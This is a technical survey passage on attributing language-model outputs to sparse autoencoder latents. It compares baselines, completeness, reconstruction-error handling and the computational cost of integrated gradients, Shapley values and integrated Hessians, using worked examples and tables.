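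Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with different seeds agreed less when they had more latents or more active latents per input, and agreed more when trained for longer. Autoencoders with a penalty on large coefficients agreed better than those that keep a fixed number of the largest ones. Many of the latents that appeared with only one seed had clear interpretations, so failed latents don't fully explain the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

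A shared latent can still get different attributions, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between the two matched directions. If ḡ is perpendicular to the first latent's direction, integrated gradients gives that latent zero attribution, while its match can have a cosine of up to 0.71 with ḡ and get a large attribution.

More recent results suggest that much of the disagreement is about how to divide a shared region of activation space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one autoencoder had a close match in the others. On average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's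 predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were mostly rare and tied to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Their directions differed from run to run, but together they spanned similar subspaces each time.

This is a reason to report attribution credit for groups of latents. With integrated gradients, a group's total credit is the dot product of ḡ with the vector the group adds to h. If the unstable latents of two autoencoders add the same vector, their total credit is therefore the same, even if the autoencoders divide that vector differently among the latents. Shapley values computed for each latent and then summed can give different totals, as the split of feature 1 showed. Treating the whole group as one player guarantees that the group gets the same credit in both autoencoders, provided that the other players are also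 the same.

Gerasimov and colleagues show that the subspaces are similar, which is weaker than showing that the unstable latents add the same vector on each input. The unstable latents' subspace may overlap with the directions of stable latents, so two autoencoders could assign different parts of h to the unstable group. Each autoencoder also leaves its own reconstruction error. Comparing attributions across seeds requires treating that error as a separate item with its own attribution, so that each autoencoder's items add up to the same activation vector. Running the later layers on the two reconstructions instead would change h, and therefore ḡ and every attribution.

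## What do the methods assume, and when do the assumptions fail?

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. The Shapley value and integrated Hessians both assume that a feature's absence has a definite meaning, that the network behaves normally on the artificial activations the methods create, that credit should add up to the change in output, and that the list of players is complete. Integrated Hessians, like integrated gradients, also require the output to change smoothly.

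### What does absence mean?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary reference point for a component such as a neuron. Using the component's average activation, or its activation on another input, keeps the network closer to its usual state. But both replacements remove only what varies across the chosen inputs. If these are all English sentences, the component still contributes whatever it contributes to English in general. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that more components had to stay in place for the model to perform well when the others were set to zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant chosen by optimisation.

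For a feature, a coefficient of zero does mean that the property is absent. Even so, there are at least four ways to define the value of a coalition:

- Zero: the absent features have coefficients of zero.
- Mean: the absent features take their average coefficients.
- Resampled: the absent features take their coefficients from randomly chosen inputs, and the value is the average output.
- Conditional: Lundberg and Lee's version, which averages only over inputs that match the current one on the features in the coalition.

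The two-feature example, with the output f₁² + f₂² + 1.2f₁f₂, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose each coefficient is either 0 or 1. Both features are on in 40% of inputs, neither is on in another 40%, and each is on alone in 10%. On an input where only feature 1 is on, the output is 1, and the Shapley values are as follows.

| Baseline | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
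| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Resampled | 1.48 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | −1.04 |
| Conditional | 1.48 | 2.76 | 0.2 | 1.04 | −1.52 |

Feature 2 gets zero attribution with the zero baseline because its coefficient is already zero. Its attribution is negative with the other three baselines because the output would be higher if feature 2 were on as often as usual. The zero baseline therefore suits questions about what each feature added to the activation vector, while the other three suit questions about why this input differs from a typical one.

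The last two rows differ because the features tend to occur together. Sarpong and Commey note that resampled and conditional values agree only when features are independent. The conditional baseline can also give a nonzero value to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose the output is f₁. On the same input, resampling gives 0.5 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2, but conditioning gives 0.65 and −0.15. Feature 2 gets a negative value because feature 1 is less likely to be on when feature 2 is off.

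Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but this doesn't always determine which baseline to use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* that x + 1 equals 1 at the obvious baseline of zero, and that a cubic can equal zero at three different points. The choice among zeros makes no difference with a single input, which gets all the credit regardless, but it can matter with two. For example, the function x₁x₂ is zero at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂, (1, 0) gives it all to x₂, and (0, 1) gives it all to x₁.

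Liu and colleagues propose starting integrated gradients from many randomly chosen coalitions and averaging the results. The average is meant to approximate the relative sizes of the Shapley values, but it doesn't satisfy completeness. In the two-feature example, when both features are on and the default baseline is zero, each feature gets 1.35, for a total of 2.7 instead of the 3.2 that completeness requires.

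Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline, and that using the mean as the baseline in several layers at once causes a mismatch. Suppose a neuron's input is −1 or 1 equally often, so its mean is 0. After a ReLU, the output is 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5. When the input is 1, the output is 0.5 above its mean, but attributions measured from the mean input add up to ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1. A baseline of zero in each layer avoids this mismatch for a ReLU, but not for a sigmoid, which turns an input of 0 into an output of 0.5.

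It is best to treat the choice of baseline as part of the question and report it with the attributions. Zero is a reasonable default for sparse autoencoder latents because most of them are zero on most inputs.

### Activations that never occur

Even if zero is a normal value for each latent, a combination of zeros may be abnormal. The Shapley value uses coalitions with such combinations, and in the earlier example of "begins with S" and "short", the coalition that contains only "short" describes a word that cannot exist. Integrated gradients scales all the features down in proportion, which creates a different kind of abnormal activation.

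Scaling down can distort attributions badly because most language models rescale activation vectors to a standard size before a layer reads them. A simple version of a readout after rescaling is

G(h) = w₁ · h / √(‖h‖² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With both features on and h = (1.6, 0.8), the output is 0.89. As α rises from 0 to 1, the vector αh grows but its direction stays the same, so the output is almost constant once αh is much longer than √ε. With ε = 0.00001, it reaches 98% of its final value in the first 1% of the path.

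The credit for each feature then depends on ε, although the output at the input doesn't.

| ε | Integrated gradients of 1 and 2 | Shapley values of 1 and 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.23, −0.34 | 0.65, 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.0000001 | 1.49, −0.60 | 0.65, 0.25 | 0.89 |

Adding feature 1 turns the vector towards w₁, and adding feature 2 turns it away. The shorter the vector, the further a small addition turns it, so the slopes become very steep near zero. A smaller ε allows even steeper slopes. The Shapley value avoids this because its only coalition near zero is the empty one.

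*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models. Most of the path from a zero baseline lay far from any real input, and averaging gradients along it gave worse attributions than the gradient at the input alone.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that replacing some of an activation's coordinates with another's will eventually produce abnormal activations unless the normal ones fill a box aligned with the axes. If they fill a disc of radius r, for example, combining one coordinate from each of two points on its edge can give a point r√2 from the centre. In trained models, they found that sparse autoencoder reconstructions and two kinds of patching all shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

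*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) comes closest to testing artificial coalitions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues moved real activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small towards various targets, in up to 100 steps, and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest.

| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
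| Latents matched for frequency and angles | 43.5 |
| Latents matched for frequency only | 49.6 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 |

When tested, combinations of latents resembled real activations only if the angles between the latents were realistic. Even then, they were less stable than real activations, which small disturbances hardly affect. But the test is harsher than a Shapley calculation because it swaps in unrelated latents, whereas a coalition keeps some of the latents that were active together on a real input.

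An unusual activation doesn't always make a result misleading. Grant and colleagues call a shift in activations harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They add that the same shift can be harmless for one claim about the network and harmful for another.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the pernicious cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts and turned on only when an intervention produced unusual activations, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions got the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. On a pronoun-choice task, two common measures of distance from natural activations identified these cases less accurately than chance. The misleading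 interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

A better test held neurons in later layers within their normal ranges and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. It worked well when individual neurons left those ranges but was less reliable when only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of intervention, which Liu and Chen designed to avoid the directions known to carry the answer. Ordinary interventions may therefore rarely mislead in this way, but the test can't rule out unusual combinations.

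These results weaken the case for checking distance alone. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean relative to the natural spread) exceeds 2. Liu and Chen found this measure inconsistent across models and tasks. The threshold also looks much too low for large components, because a typical point in a 1,000-dimensional normal distribution has a Mahalanobis distance of about 32.

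*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers weak evidence that interventions can keep activations normal. Its interventions on Google's Gemma 3 changed the length of activations by no more than about 10% and left their cosine similarity to the originals above 0.99. But the middle 90% of similarities between natural activations were between 0.997 and 1, so an activation with a similarity of 0.99 could still be abnormal.

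Several remedies keep the calculation closer to real data. The conditional baseline does this for coalitions, but it credits features that the network ignores. One can average integrated gradients over baselines taken from real inputs, but the straight lines between real inputs can still pass through unrealistic ones. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes this point about genetic data and proposes paths based on observed cohorts.

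Other methods use a curved path instead of a straight one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Manifold Integrated Gradients as following a surface that a generative model has learned from the data. Geodesic Integrated Gradients, from *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), derives its path from the explained model's gradients. It needs no generative model, but its path may stray from the data. Curved paths still satisfy completeness, but unlike a straight path, they can assign attribution to a direction along which the activation vector has no component.

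Grant and colleagues reduce the problem of unnatural activations by penalising them while training a learned form of patching. That doesn't help with the Shapley value, because the coalitions determine the activations. A simpler precaution is to remove only a few latents and leave the rest of the activation in place.

### Should credit add up to the output?

The commenter who rejected completeness under Apollo Research's post extended the objection to attribution in general, including credit for decisions, and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. One author replied that attributions need some kind of normalisation, because unbounded numbers hardly seem to be attributions. Neither was very confident, and the author did not claim that integrated gradients is the only correct method.

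The reply is a good argument for some limit on the total, but not for this particular limit. Apollo Research itself gives up completeness when it combines attributions from many inputs. If a feature has an attribution of 1 on one input and −1 on another, the average is 0, which hides the feature's influence. Apollo Research therefore uses the root mean square, which is 1 here but doesn't preserve the total.

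Completeness has a more specific cost when players can substitute for one another. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, rewrite the Shapley value as what a player produces alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions with others. Negative interactions therefore reduce its credit. They give an example with eight players, each either 0 or 1:

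max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

With everyone present, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Player 8 produces more alone than player 4 does (7 versus 4) but has a lower Shapley value (2.5 versus 3.25). Any of the first four players can produce the first unit of their group's output, so they share it equally, and player 4 gets the other 3 units. In the second group, any player can produce the first 6 units, so all four share those equally, and player 8 gets only the last unit.

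Saturation has the same effect. Chang and colleagues give the example 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄). Player 1 or player 2 alone nearly maximises the first term, so player 1's Shapley value is 2.51, lower than player 3's 3.73, even though player 1 has a larger effect alone than player 3 does.

Chang and colleagues argue that completeness is reasonable in convex games, where no interaction is negative and everyone benefits from forming the full group. Since neural networks often have negative interactions, they propose aggregated positive interactions (API), which uses the rewritten Shapley formula but sets every negative interaction to zero. In convex games, API equals the Shapley value. In the eight-player example, it gives 7 to player 8 and 4 to player 4.

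Whether the Shapley value undervalues player 8 depends on whether we want to measure the effect of removing a player or what the player produces alone. Removing player 8 lowers the output by only 1, because others still supply 6, while removing player 4 lowers it by 3. The Shapley value ranks these two players by the effect of removing them. API ranks them by what they produce alone, which is exactly what API equals when no interaction is positive. Here the API values add up to 32, almost three times the output.

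API also hides the kind of interference that superposition causes. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane and no bias, adding feature 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. API attributes 1 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2, so the attributions don't show this effect. Chang and colleagues caution against discarding negative interactions when decreases in the output are meaningful, and they test milder versions.

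API breaks additivity as well as completeness, and the size of its attributions can change when the output's sign is flipped. In the two-feature example with both features on, API gives each feature 1.6 for the squared length but −1 for the negative of the squared length. This is awkward for language models, where the output is often the difference between two words' scores and either word could come first.

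In tests on image and text classifiers, API gave more concentrated attributions than the Shapley value. In a review saying that a film "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", estimated Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted the whole phrase. API's result is easier to read, but that doesn't show that its attributions are more accurate. When Chang and colleagues added or removed image patches according to the patches' attributions, KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, sometimes scored better than API.

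### The part that no latent explains

The latents of a sparse autoencoder never account for the whole activation vector. Leaving aside a constant term, the vector is

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e,

where e is the reconstruction error. It belongs to no latent, but the later layers still read it. A researcher can drop e, freeze it at its original value or make it a player.

Suppose that in the two-feature example, an autoencoder has found feature 1 but missed feature 2. When both features are on, its only latent contributes (1, 0), and e is (0.6, 0.8). If the output is again the squared length, the latent's credit depends on how the attribution method treats e.

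| Treatment of e | Baseline output | Full output | Credit to the latent | Credit to e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Frozen | 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | none |
| Player | 0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If the reconstruction error e is dropped, the attributions explain the output for the reconstruction, which is 1, instead of the network's actual output of 3.2. Freezing e keeps the actual output but gives the latent all of its interaction with the missed feature. Completeness still holds, because the output at the baseline is now 1. Making e a player splits the interaction between e and the latent, and shows how much the autoencoder left unexplained. But e may combine many missed features, so its credit can be hard to interpret.

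Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, freeze the error. For a set N of the most active latents on a prompt, they define the activation for a coalition S as

h(S) = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ, with the sum running over the latents in N but not in S.

Everything else stays in place, including e and the less active latents, so the full coalition reproduces the original activation exactly. Leaving these terms in place also keeps the activation vector away from zero in most cases, which avoids the problem with rescaling.

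*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) holds the reconstruction error constant when calculating gradients. It adds the reconstruction to the activation and subtracts an identical copy that blocks gradients. The two cancel, so the network's output is unchanged, but gradients can pass through the latents.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computations in image-generating models, gives the errors their own nodes in the attribution graph. It counts the constant term separately, so the error nodes contain only what the learned features failed to capture.

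Freezing the reconstruction error is sound for the layer whose latents are the players, because the rules of the game hold everything else constant. It can fail in a later layer, where the error changes when the latents are removed. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and predicted how the latents in the next layer would change. Li then inserted the predicted coefficients into the network while keeping that layer's original error. On a subject-verb agreement task, the more accurate of two predictions of the latents gave a mean error of 0.285 in the change in output, compared with 0.146 for the less accurate one and 0.237 for predicting no change. In the actual network, the reconstruction error also changes and offsets part of the change in the latents, which freezing leaves out.

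### Outputs that jump

The Shapley value doesn't use derivatives, so it can handle sudden jumps in the output. Integrated gradients adds up slopes, so it misses jumps. Integrated Hessians misses both jumps and the kinks that softplus smooths out.

Jumps arise when the output is itself a latent in a later layer and the autoencoder uses a TopK rule. This rule computes a score for every latent, keeps the k largest positive scores as coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a latent needs a score above 1 to be among the k largest, and its score rises steadily from 0 to 1.5 along the path. Its coefficient stays at 0 for two thirds of the path, jumps to 1 and then rises to 1.5. Integrated gradients captures only the final rise of 0.5. The cells of integrated Hessians add up to 0.09 when computed from the ordinary derivatives on either side of the jump.

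Such jumps are common. Across five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, Li found that removing one latent changed which latents the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in coefficients. That share was only 5% for a pair of ReLU autoencoders, whose coefficients rise continuously from zero.

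Li solves this by predicting the scores, which don't jump, and applying the TopK rule afterwards. The problem doesn't arise if the players are the latents of one layer and the output is the network's final score, because the autoencoder selects its latents before the calculation begins and the selection stays fixed as their coefficients change.

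## Why does the cost of Shapley values and integrated Hessians grow so fast?

An exact Shapley value requires the network's output for every coalition, and each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Integrated Hessians instead computes a value for every pair of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Random sampling reduces the Shapley calculation to a manageable number of network evaluations, but the error shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows.

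### Counting coalitions

With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions: 1,024 for 10 players, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. An exact calculation runs the network once for each coalition, with the absent players masked (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023, *HarsanyiNet*). For 100 players that means about 1.3 × 10³⁰ runs, which would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years at a million runs per second.

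The same 2ⁿ outputs determine every player's Shapley value and all the interaction indices, so exact values for pairs require no further runs. Players whose actual value equals their baseline value don't add to n, because adding them to a coalition doesn't change the output. With a baseline of zero, n is therefore the number of autoencoder latents that are active on the input.

### Sampling orders

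To avoid 2ⁿ runs, the usual method averages each player's marginal contributions over m randomly chosen orders instead of all n! orders. Each order takes n + 1 runs, including the baseline, and gives one marginal contribution per player.

If a player's marginal contributions have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimate after m orders is σ/√m. In the two-feature example, feature 1 contributes 1 or 2.2 with equal probability, so σ is 0.6. The standard error is 0.06 after 100 orders and 0.006 after 10,000, so each extra decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many orders.

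Rozemberczki and colleagues also describe guarantees for a finite number of orders. One uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, after m orders, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2mε²/R²), where R is the range of the player's marginal contributions. With R = 1.2, 266 orders are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% probability. If 10,000 players all have this range, 929 orders are enough to keep all their errors below 0.1 with the same probability. The number of orders therefore grows slowly with the number of players, and most of the growth in cost comes from the n + 1 runs in each order.

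That guarantee is of limited use with 10,000 players, because a typical attribution may be far smaller than 0.1. Suppose any one of 10,000 latents is enough to produce an output of 1. The first latent in each order gets all the credit, so every latent has a Shapley value of 0.0001. After 1,000 orders, at least 9,000 latents still have an estimate of zero, and the others have estimates at least ten times the true value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about a million orders.

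Choosing the orders more carefully can reduce the error without extra computation. Rozemberczki and colleagues mention a simple method, which is to follow each random order with its reverse. Any two features then each come second once, so averaging the two orders splits their interaction equally. If the output contains no interactions among three or more features, one order and its reverse are therefore enough to give the exact Shapley values. This is true of squared length for any number of features.

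Averaging an order with its reverse leaves some error when three features interact. If a neuron outputs 1 only when all three features are present, the average gives 1/2 to the first and last features and 0 to the middle one, when each should get 1/3. The variance is still half of what two independent orders would give. Pairing also helps KernelSHAP, which fits Shapley values to a sample of coalitions by least squares. According to Rozemberczki and colleagues, pairing each sampled coalition with its complement made KernelSHAP converge about ten times faster.

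### The difficulty lies in averaging

A cleverer exact method might avoid the 2ⁿ runs. To see what it would have to do, suppose that each player other than i is present with probability q, independently of the rest. Let eᵢ(q) be the average amount that i then adds to the output. Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that the Shapley value is the average of eᵢ(q) over all q from 0 to 1:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ eᵢ(q) dq.

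For the three-feature neuron, feature 1 adds 1 if both other features are present and 0 otherwise, so e₁(q) = q². Its integral is 1/3, as before. In general, eᵢ(q) is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so its values at n points determine it. Here, the values 0, 1/4 and 1 at q = 0, 1/2 and 1 are enough to recover q² and its integral.

Each of these values is the difference between two expected outputs, one with player i present and one without. A Shapley value therefore requires only 2n expected outputs, if they can be computed exactly. The computation grows exponentially only if finding an expected output means going through all the coalitions.

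Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, extend this argument from the Shapley value to other power indices, which are weighted averages of a feature's marginal contributions. They assume that the features are independent and take finitely many values, and that a coalition's value is the average output when the absent features vary at random. If an index's weights depend only on the size of the coalition, 2n expected outputs and a polynomial fit are enough to compute it.

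They also show that a fast method for the index gives a fast method for expected outputs whenever the index gives positive weight to the empty coalition. Shapley values add up to the actual output minus the expected output, so subtracting their sum from the actual output leaves the expected output. The Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy this completeness property, so its proof needs polynomial interpolation again.

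Of two simple measures, only one meets the condition on the empty coalition. The first credits a feature with what it produces alone. This involves the average output when all features vary, so it is as hard to compute as expected outputs in general. The second credits a feature with the drop in output when it is removed. This measure gives the empty coalition no weight and is easy to compute because only one feature varies.

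Barceló and colleagues prove that interaction indices whose weights depend only on coalition size are tractable for exactly the models whose expected outputs are tractable. Computing the Banzhaf value takes only two expected outputs, because it corresponds to eᵢ(1/2) and requires no integral.

The expected output is easy to compute for linear regression, where it equals the output at the average input, but hard to compute for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid. A network with a single sigmoid neuron is a logistic regression, so the computation is already hard for networks much smaller than a language model.

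The converse result does not cover a fixed baseline of zero, where computing the "expected" output with every feature absent takes a single run. Exact Shapley values are still hard to compute with that baseline. Janizek and colleagues cite a 2009 paper on weighted voting games as showing that computing Shapley values and their interaction indices is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In a weighted voting game, a coalition is worth 1 if its members' weights reach a quota and 0 otherwise. Such a game is equivalent to a neuron with a sharp threshold, where absent players are inputs set to zero.

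If the weights are small whole numbers, one can count the coalitions of each size and total weight by filling in a table, player by player. A layer of several neurons needs a table with one axis per neuron, so the table's size grows exponentially with the layer's width. Consistent with this, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) reports that for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, Shapley-based attributions are efficient to compute when width and sparsity are both fixed, but hard even at constant depth.

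These results apply to computing exact values in the worst case. They don't rule out good estimates from sampled orders, or fast exact methods for models with suitable structure.

### Trees, HarsanyiNet and tensor networks

Decision trees are the best-known exception. A tree tests a series of conditions on the features and returns the value stored at the leaf it reaches. Its output is a sum over leaves, and each leaf's term depends only on the features along the path to it. In a tree of depth 6, a leaf involves at most six features, or 64 coalitions, however many features the data contain. A forest of 100 such trees has at most 6,400 leaves, so plain enumeration takes at most about 410,000 steps. TreeSHAP reduces this further with dynamic programming that uses the polynomial structure of tree models, as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) notes. Neither method applies to a transformer, because it has no leaves.

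HarsanyiNet computes exact Shapley values in one forward pass because its architecture is built around Harsanyi dividends, the parts of the output that belong to particular coalitions. Each unit may depend only on a certain set of inputs and must be zero when any input in that set is masked. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units.

A unit of this kind has only one nonzero dividend, which belongs to its full set of inputs and equals the unit's activation. Shapley values therefore split the unit's weighted contribution equally among those inputs. With n inputs and M units, adding up the shares takes on the order of nM operations, which is negligible compared with the forward pass.

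The method works because a network with M units has at most M nonzero dividends instead of 2ⁿ. To guarantee this, Chen and colleagues insert a step between the linear layer and the ReLU that sets a unit to zero if any of the earlier units it depends on is zero. Existing language models lack this step. Training a HarsanyiNet to imitate one would produce exact attributions only for the imitation, and its errors would carry over to any claim about the original.

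*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) introduces TN-SHAP, which fits a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original around a particular input. It then computes exact Shapley values for the surrogate rather than for the original model. The surrogate is a tensor network, which stores a huge table of numbers as a product of smaller tables.

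The simplest kind is a chain of matrices. Feature i contributes a matrix Aᵢ if it is present and Bᵢ if it is absent, and multiplying along the chain gives the coalition's value. To average over coalitions in which each feature is independently present with probability q, we can replace each matrix with qAᵢ + (1 − q)Bᵢ and multiply once. One pass along the chain replaces 2ⁿ runs because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages.

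Heidari and colleagues use an equivalent calculation that takes 2n passes for one Shapley value, 2n² for all of them and 4(n − 1) for one pair. The size of the matrices determines how much computation each pass takes. For the squared length of a vector in d dimensions, matrices with d + 2 rows and columns are enough, because the chain only has to carry a constant, the vector built so far and its squared length. Their size therefore depends on the number of dimensions in the layer, not the number of features. For a deep network, matrices this small aren't guaranteed to be enough, and a good fit may need much larger ones.

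If the surrogate's value for every coalition is within ε of the network's, each Shapley value computed from the surrogate is within 2ε of the network's, and each pair's interaction is within 4ε. But finding the worst error over all coalitions would again take 2ⁿ runs, so in practice one can only measure the fit on a sample.

The tests on real data used small networks with 8 to 10 inputs. Fitting a surrogate took about 250 runs of the original network, compared with 1,024 for enumerating every subset of 10 inputs. On a diabetes dataset, the estimates had a cosine similarity to the exact values of 0.994 for single features, 0.637 for pairs and 0.143 for trios.

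Much of TN-SHAP's reported speed depends on dividing the surrogate's fitting time among many inputs. Once the surrogate was fitted, TN-SHAP took 2.8 milliseconds per input for single features, while KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method for interactions, took 87.5 milliseconds at similar accuracy. Including each input's share of the fitting time raises TN-SHAP's figure to 68.2 milliseconds. Its advantage was clearer for pairs, at 69 milliseconds compared with 633.

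Heidari and colleagues also tested synthetic functions with 50 and 100 inputs, of which only a tenth affected the output. With ten runs per input, the surrogates explained at least 90% of the variance on average. Heidari and colleagues report that the method can perform poorly when activations saturate or the function changes abruptly, and they mention interpreting a network's internal workings only as a possible future use. Their procedure for the small networks includes 2n² specially chosen runs for the fit. At 10,000 latents that would be 200 million runs, more than sampling 1,000 orders requires.

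### Counting the work for integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians doesn't use coalitions, so it avoids this exponential growth. Its running time comes from computing second derivatives, which a program can do without writing out the whole Hessian. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with a chosen vector and differentiates the result. This gives a Hessian-vector product (HVP), which takes a small multiple of the time needed to compute one gradient.

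The Hessian-vector product (HVP) H wⱼ gives the interactions of feature j at one point on the path, where H is the Hessian with respect to the activations and wⱼ is the feature's direction. Its dot product with each other feature's direction is the second derivative for that pair of features. One HVP therefore produces one row of the matrix at one point. All n rows at k points take n × k HVPs, and a single feature's row takes k. The diagonal also needs first derivatives, which add k gradients in total.

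The original formula appears to need more points than this, since it integrates over two variables, α and β, but it reduces to the single integral given earlier. To derive that integral, write H(s) for the second derivative at a fraction s = αβ of the path. Hold α fixed and replace β with s/α, so that dβ = ds/α and s runs from 0 to α:

∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ H(αβ) dβ dα = ∫₀¹ ∫₀^α s H(s) (1/α) ds dα.

Now swap the order of integration. For a given s, α runs from s to 1, and the integral of 1/α over that range is −ln s. This leaves

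∫₀¹ s(−ln s) H(s) ds.

The published approximation uses a square grid of values for α and β. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 entries but only 25 different products, so nearly half of the work repeats an earlier calculation. The grid also places its points at the upper ends of their intervals, which makes the sum too large. In the two-feature example, where the off-diagonal cell should be 0.3, this grid gives 0.39. The single integral gives 0.304 with seven points, each in the middle of its interval. Moving the grid points to the middle would also fix the error in this example, but would take 27 separate calculations.

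### How many points does the path need?

About 50 points are often enough, as noted earlier, but a sharper softplus needs more. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues claim an upper bound of

k ≤ O(nβ²/ε),

where n is the number of inputs, ε is the tolerated error and β now stands for the sharpness of the softplus bend. The O means that the bound ignores constant factors, and here it also ignores the size of the weights and the length of the path. Doubling the sharpness could therefore require four times as many points.

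The proof in Janizek and colleagues' preprint has a gap. Its estimate of the error in an off-diagonal cell contains the factor (2k − 1)/k, which approaches 2 as k grows, so adding points does not shrink the estimate. Their experiments do support the general trend. In randomly initialised networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, a smoother softplus required fewer points, and the difference was larger in the deeper network.

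An earlier example shows how using too few points can give the wrong answer. For three directions in a plane and a bias of −0.2, the correct cell for features 1 and 2 is about −0.37, and the kink lies 40% of the way along the path. With a sharpness of 100, 50 equally spaced points give −0.37. With a sharpness of 1,000, the peak in the second derivative is narrower than the gap between those points, so the sum either misses most of the peak or overcounts it. The result is −0.05 if the kink falls between two points and −0.92 if a point lands on it. In this example, the number of points has to grow in proportion to the sharpness, which is slower than the claimed bound allows.

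Completeness means the cells should add up to the output minus the baseline output. If they don't, the path needs more points. A correct sum doesn't guarantee that the path has enough points, because errors in different cells could cancel.

### From 100 latents to 10,000

Suppose 50 points are enough. The table compares 100 active latents at one position in a text with 10,000 active latents across many positions. Sampled Shapley values use 1,000 orders. Sampled Shapley interactions treat each pair separately, using 200 coalitions per pair and four runs per coalition.

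| Calculation | Unit of work | 100 latents | 10,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values and interactions | forward pass | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |
| Sampled Shapley values | forward pass | 101,000 | 10 million |
| Sampled Shapley interactions | forward pass | 4 million | 40 billion |
| Integrated gradients | backward pass | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Hessians | HVP | 5,000 | 500,000 |

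Integrated gradients needs by far the least computation because one backward pass gives the slope for every latent at once, so the amount barely depends on the number of latents. For 100 latents, the 5,000 HVPs that integrated Hessians needs are feasible for a single prompt, but the 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions that exact Shapley values need are not. At 10,000 latents, integrated Hessians takes 500,000 HVPs for one prompt and one output, and a study usually needs many prompts.

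An HVP takes more compute than a forward pass, so counts of the two aren't directly comparable. The methods also produce different outputs. Sampled Shapley values give one number per latent, while integrated Hessians gives one per pair of latents. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 latents, but 10,000 latents have about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion trios. Even with unlimited compute, we would still have to find the few interactions worth looking at.

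For very small games, there are fewer coalitions to evaluate than Hessian-vector products (HVPs) to compute. Eight features give 256 coalitions, while integrated Hessians would need 400 HVPs. Enumerating the coalitions also gives exact Shapley values and doesn't require choosing a path. From nine features on, there are more coalitions than HVPs.

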